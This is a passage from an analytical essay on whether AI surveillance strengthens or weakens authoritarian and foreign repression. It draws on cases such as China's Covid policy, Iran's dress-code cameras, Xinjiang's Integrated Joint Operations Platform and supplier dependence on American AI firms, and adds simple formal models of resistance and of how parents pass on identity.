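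Anastasopoulos and Lian think that governments often switch abruptly between strict and loose control. Their main example is China's Covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. Beijing dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, then detained or pressured some of the protesters. This is good evidence that surveillance didn't prevent protest, but weaker evidence that false alarms caused it, because people were angry about the lockdowns themselves and the policy had become very expensive.

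### Who would make the arrests?

AI surveillance can identify an opponent, but somebody still has to act on the information to stop him. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that rulers with such surveillance still depend on people to use force, and that those people may shirk, defect or disobey, as most of the Bengal Army did in 1857.

Iran's government, for example, installed AI-equipped cameras after the protests of 2022 to catch women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions joined the largest protests since the revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The government still needed gunmen despite the cameras, and it may have brought in foreigners partly because it couldn't count on enough Iranians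 to shoot protesters.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued instead that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, nobody would be left to refuse an order. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* likewise predicts that AI will help governments automate violence as well as surveillance.

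Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, distinguishes replacing subordinates from watching them more closely. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, fears that closer watching will root out officials who quietly delay, leak or refuse. China tried closer watching with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to abandon it under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring. That supports Lian, because the officials were still powerful enough to get rid of the system.

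AI has begun to replace people, starting with desk jobs. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its newsreaders aren't real people, and Gunitsky notes that an artificial newsreader can't interrupt a broadcast with an anti-war sign, as one Russian journalist did in 2022. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

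But newsreaders are far easier to automate than people who can search a house, guard prisoners or calm a crowd. Armed drones are already good at killing, so governments may be able to automate lethal force well before ordinary policing. A ruler who replaced unreliable policemen with drones at that stage would have obedient enforcers, but they would deal with demonstrations much more brutally. Lian's argument therefore seems stronger for the next few years, while the replacement argument seems stronger if robots become able to do most physical police work.

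Gunitsky also objects that automation would leave rulers dependent on a few engineers whose work they don't understand. He compares the engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which abandoned the emperor Nero for a rival. The engineers could hide or delay warnings while someone else seized power. That would seriously endanger a ruler, but it may not help the people he is repressing much. The sepoys who rebelled in 1857 came from the same villages as many of the civilians who joined them. A few hundred well-paid engineers, perhaps living in another country, would have no such ties, and might help one general overthrow another without siding with protesters.

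### Do people object to being watched?

Many Chinese people support surveillance, at least when they think of it as a way to catch criminals. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested how people react when reminded of its other purposes. In spring 2023 they surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users, most of them under forty. All participants read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, to repress dissidents, or both.

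Participants who learned of these purposes were less willing to accept any of the four measures in the survey, and their support fell most for the more intrusive ones. People largely accepted cameras in streets and housing compounds, but far fewer would accept the state tracking their phone's location or monitoring their phone use. Chen and Zhan suggest that people tolerate surveillance until its risks seem to outweigh its benefits. This resembles the idea of a threshold around sacred things, with private life in place of religion.

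Police seem to prefer phone tracking, the kind of surveillance that people like least. Officers whom Chen and Zhan interviewed in a southern Chinese city in 2022 favored it because it was convenient and accurate. However, the survey measured approval rather than resistance, and people who dislike phone tracking may do nothing about it. Participants may also have hidden some disapproval because they were answering online in a country that monitors the internet, so the true fall in support could be larger than the one measured.

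Protesters in several countries have turned out despite surveillance. Georgians began demonstrating in late 2024, when their government suspended its effort to join the European Union. They continued for more than a year, though in much smaller crowds, while police used facial recognition to fine people for blocking roads. In 2025 huge numbers of people protested in Turkey after police arrested the mayor of Istanbul, and the police used camera footage to track some of them down. In Serbia, student-led protests grew in early 2025, soon after Amnesty International reported that the authorities had put spyware on activists' phones. These cases show that mass protest is possible under surveillance, but they are poor evidence that surveillance provokes it, because people had larger grievances and nobody knows how many stayed at home out of fear. All three countries still held contested elections,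 and most protesters risked fines or short detentions rather than years in a camp.

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein agrees that AI makes repression faster and cheaper, but stresses that it also helps activists organise and expose corruption. Surveillance may weaken that advantage. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues write in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026) that surveillance makes it harder to organise anonymously, and that early organisers often depend on anonymity.

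### Xinjiang

The case closest to AI-assisted repression by a foreign power is in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The region has roughly 12 million Uyghurs, who speak a Turkic language and are mostly Muslim. The Chinese government considers Xinjiang an inseparable part of China, but many Uyghurs see Chinese rule as foreign.

After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2009 and several attacks on civilians, the Chinese government began a campaign against what it called terrorism and religious extremism. From 2017 it held hundreds of thousands of people in camps without trial, and by many estimates more than a million. Carrozza and colleagues describe a surveillance system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. Police bring such information together mainly through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of six systems that Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare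 in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. According to leaked documents, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps.

The authorities had evidently set a very low threshold for suspicion, since so many people can't all have been planning violence. Yet no large revolt followed in Xinjiang, as one should have if punishing innocent people reliably caused revolts. This is probably the strongest evidence against relying on the calibration dilemma to limit repression. A government that detains enough people removes many of those who might have organised or joined a backlash.

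AI's contribution to this is harder to judge. The regional government also advertised around 90,000 security jobs in about a year, built checkpoints throughout the cities and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. Software picked out many of the suspects, but people arrested and guarded them. Xinjiang therefore shows what AI can do for a state with an enormous police force, but it doesn't show that AI lets a state do without one. The Chinese facial-recognition study doesn't settle the question either, because its main analysis leaves out provincial governments' contracts, which make up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's police AI contracts.

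The quiet also does not show that Uyghurs have changed their convictions. Nobody can run a reliable opinion survey where a wrong answer could lead to detention, and a decline in public prayer would be weak evidence that people had lost their faith.

China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026 and covers all 55 of the country's recognised minorities, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools. It also forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, as Lopez and Ottinger (2026) explain in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*. These rules suggest that the government isn't confident minorities have accepted its values, since it would otherwise have less reason to regulate what they tell their children.

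#### What if the state could watch parents?

The simple model of how parents pass on identity assumed that a government couldn't make their efforts at home more costly. Surveillance might do just that. Let the cost of effort be *cd*²/2, where *c* was previously 1. Parents then choose *d* = *V*(1 − *q*)/*c*, and the chance that the child keeps their identity becomes

*P* = *q* + *V*(1 − *q*)²/*c*.

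In the earlier example, closing a minority's schools backfired when parents cared a lot (*V* = 0.9), because *P* rose from 0.74 to 0.83. If the government also increases the cost of effort by about 14 per cent, *P* falls back to 0.74 and the closure no longer backfires. If the cost doubles, *P* falls to 0.46. Repression could therefore change the next generation's convictions even if no adults change their minds.

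The result depends on parents not becoming more determined. If the cost doubled, *V* would have to rise from 0.9 to about 1.6 to bring *P* back to 0.74. A parent whose brother is in a camp might well become that determined, or might decide the children are safer knowing nothing.

For now the state would struggle to monitor what parents say. Lopez and Ottinger found that AI models would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, and they argue that AI is worse at policing minority languages than most people assume. But they tested what the models would write, and the police may have better systems for monitoring speech. The weakness seems temporary, because the Chinese state is building collections of minority-language text and speech that AI can learn from.

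### Would the same methods work for a foreign power?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns governments repressing people they consider their own citizens. Such governments already have identity photographs, phone records and a police force that speaks the language. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that AI is much better at recognising someone already on file than at picking out an unknown troublemaker, so an occupier would first have to build those records. British rulers of India used biometric records to classify their subjects, according to a history that Sania and colleagues cite. But several peoples revolted when Rome tried to register them before it had firm control. An occupier that demanded everyone's photographs and phone records might provoke resistance before the system could help suppress it.

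People would probably also be more suspicious of a foreign power's motives. Chen and Zhan's participants accepted street cameras partly because they associated them with public safety. People are less likely to believe that an occupying army is searching their phones to protect them, although nobody seems to have tested this experimentally. Foreign surveillance would also give nationalists and clerics an outsider to blame.

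On the other hand, a foreign power may care less about arresting innocent people, because they can't vote against it and many of its own citizens will never hear of them. Israel's Lavender, another of the systems Sania and colleagues compare, reportedly picks out suspected militants in Gaza to attack. A false alarm there can get an innocent person killed, but the people at risk have no say in choosing the government that sets the threshold.

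A dominant power could take part in another country's repression without governing it directly, by supplying the technology to a friendly ruler, much as earlier empires governed through local princes. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning police contracts in areas with recent unrest. A government that already holds its citizens' records, and whose police belong to the same nation as the protesters, would avoid some of an occupier's problems. But its citizens could still resent the foreign power's involvement. Iranians blamed the United States for the shah's repression, and a cleric whose followers had been arrested with the help of American or Chinese software could easily preach against the country that supplied it.

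The supplier would gain considerable power over such a ruler. As Gunitsky observes, most authoritarian governments can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' plans. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who relied on either model to watch his opponents would have lost access to it.

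An interruption like that could be much more dangerous than the loss of a garrison. Suppose again that resistance equals grievance multiplied by opportunity, and that surveillance raises grievance from 5 to 6 but cuts opportunity from 0.5 to 0.2. Resistance then falls from 2.5 to 1.2. If the system fails and opportunity returns to 0.5, resistance rises to 3, above the original 2.5. A faulty update or a quarrel with a supplier could also shut down surveillance in every province on the same day, whereas garrisons usually left one province at a time.
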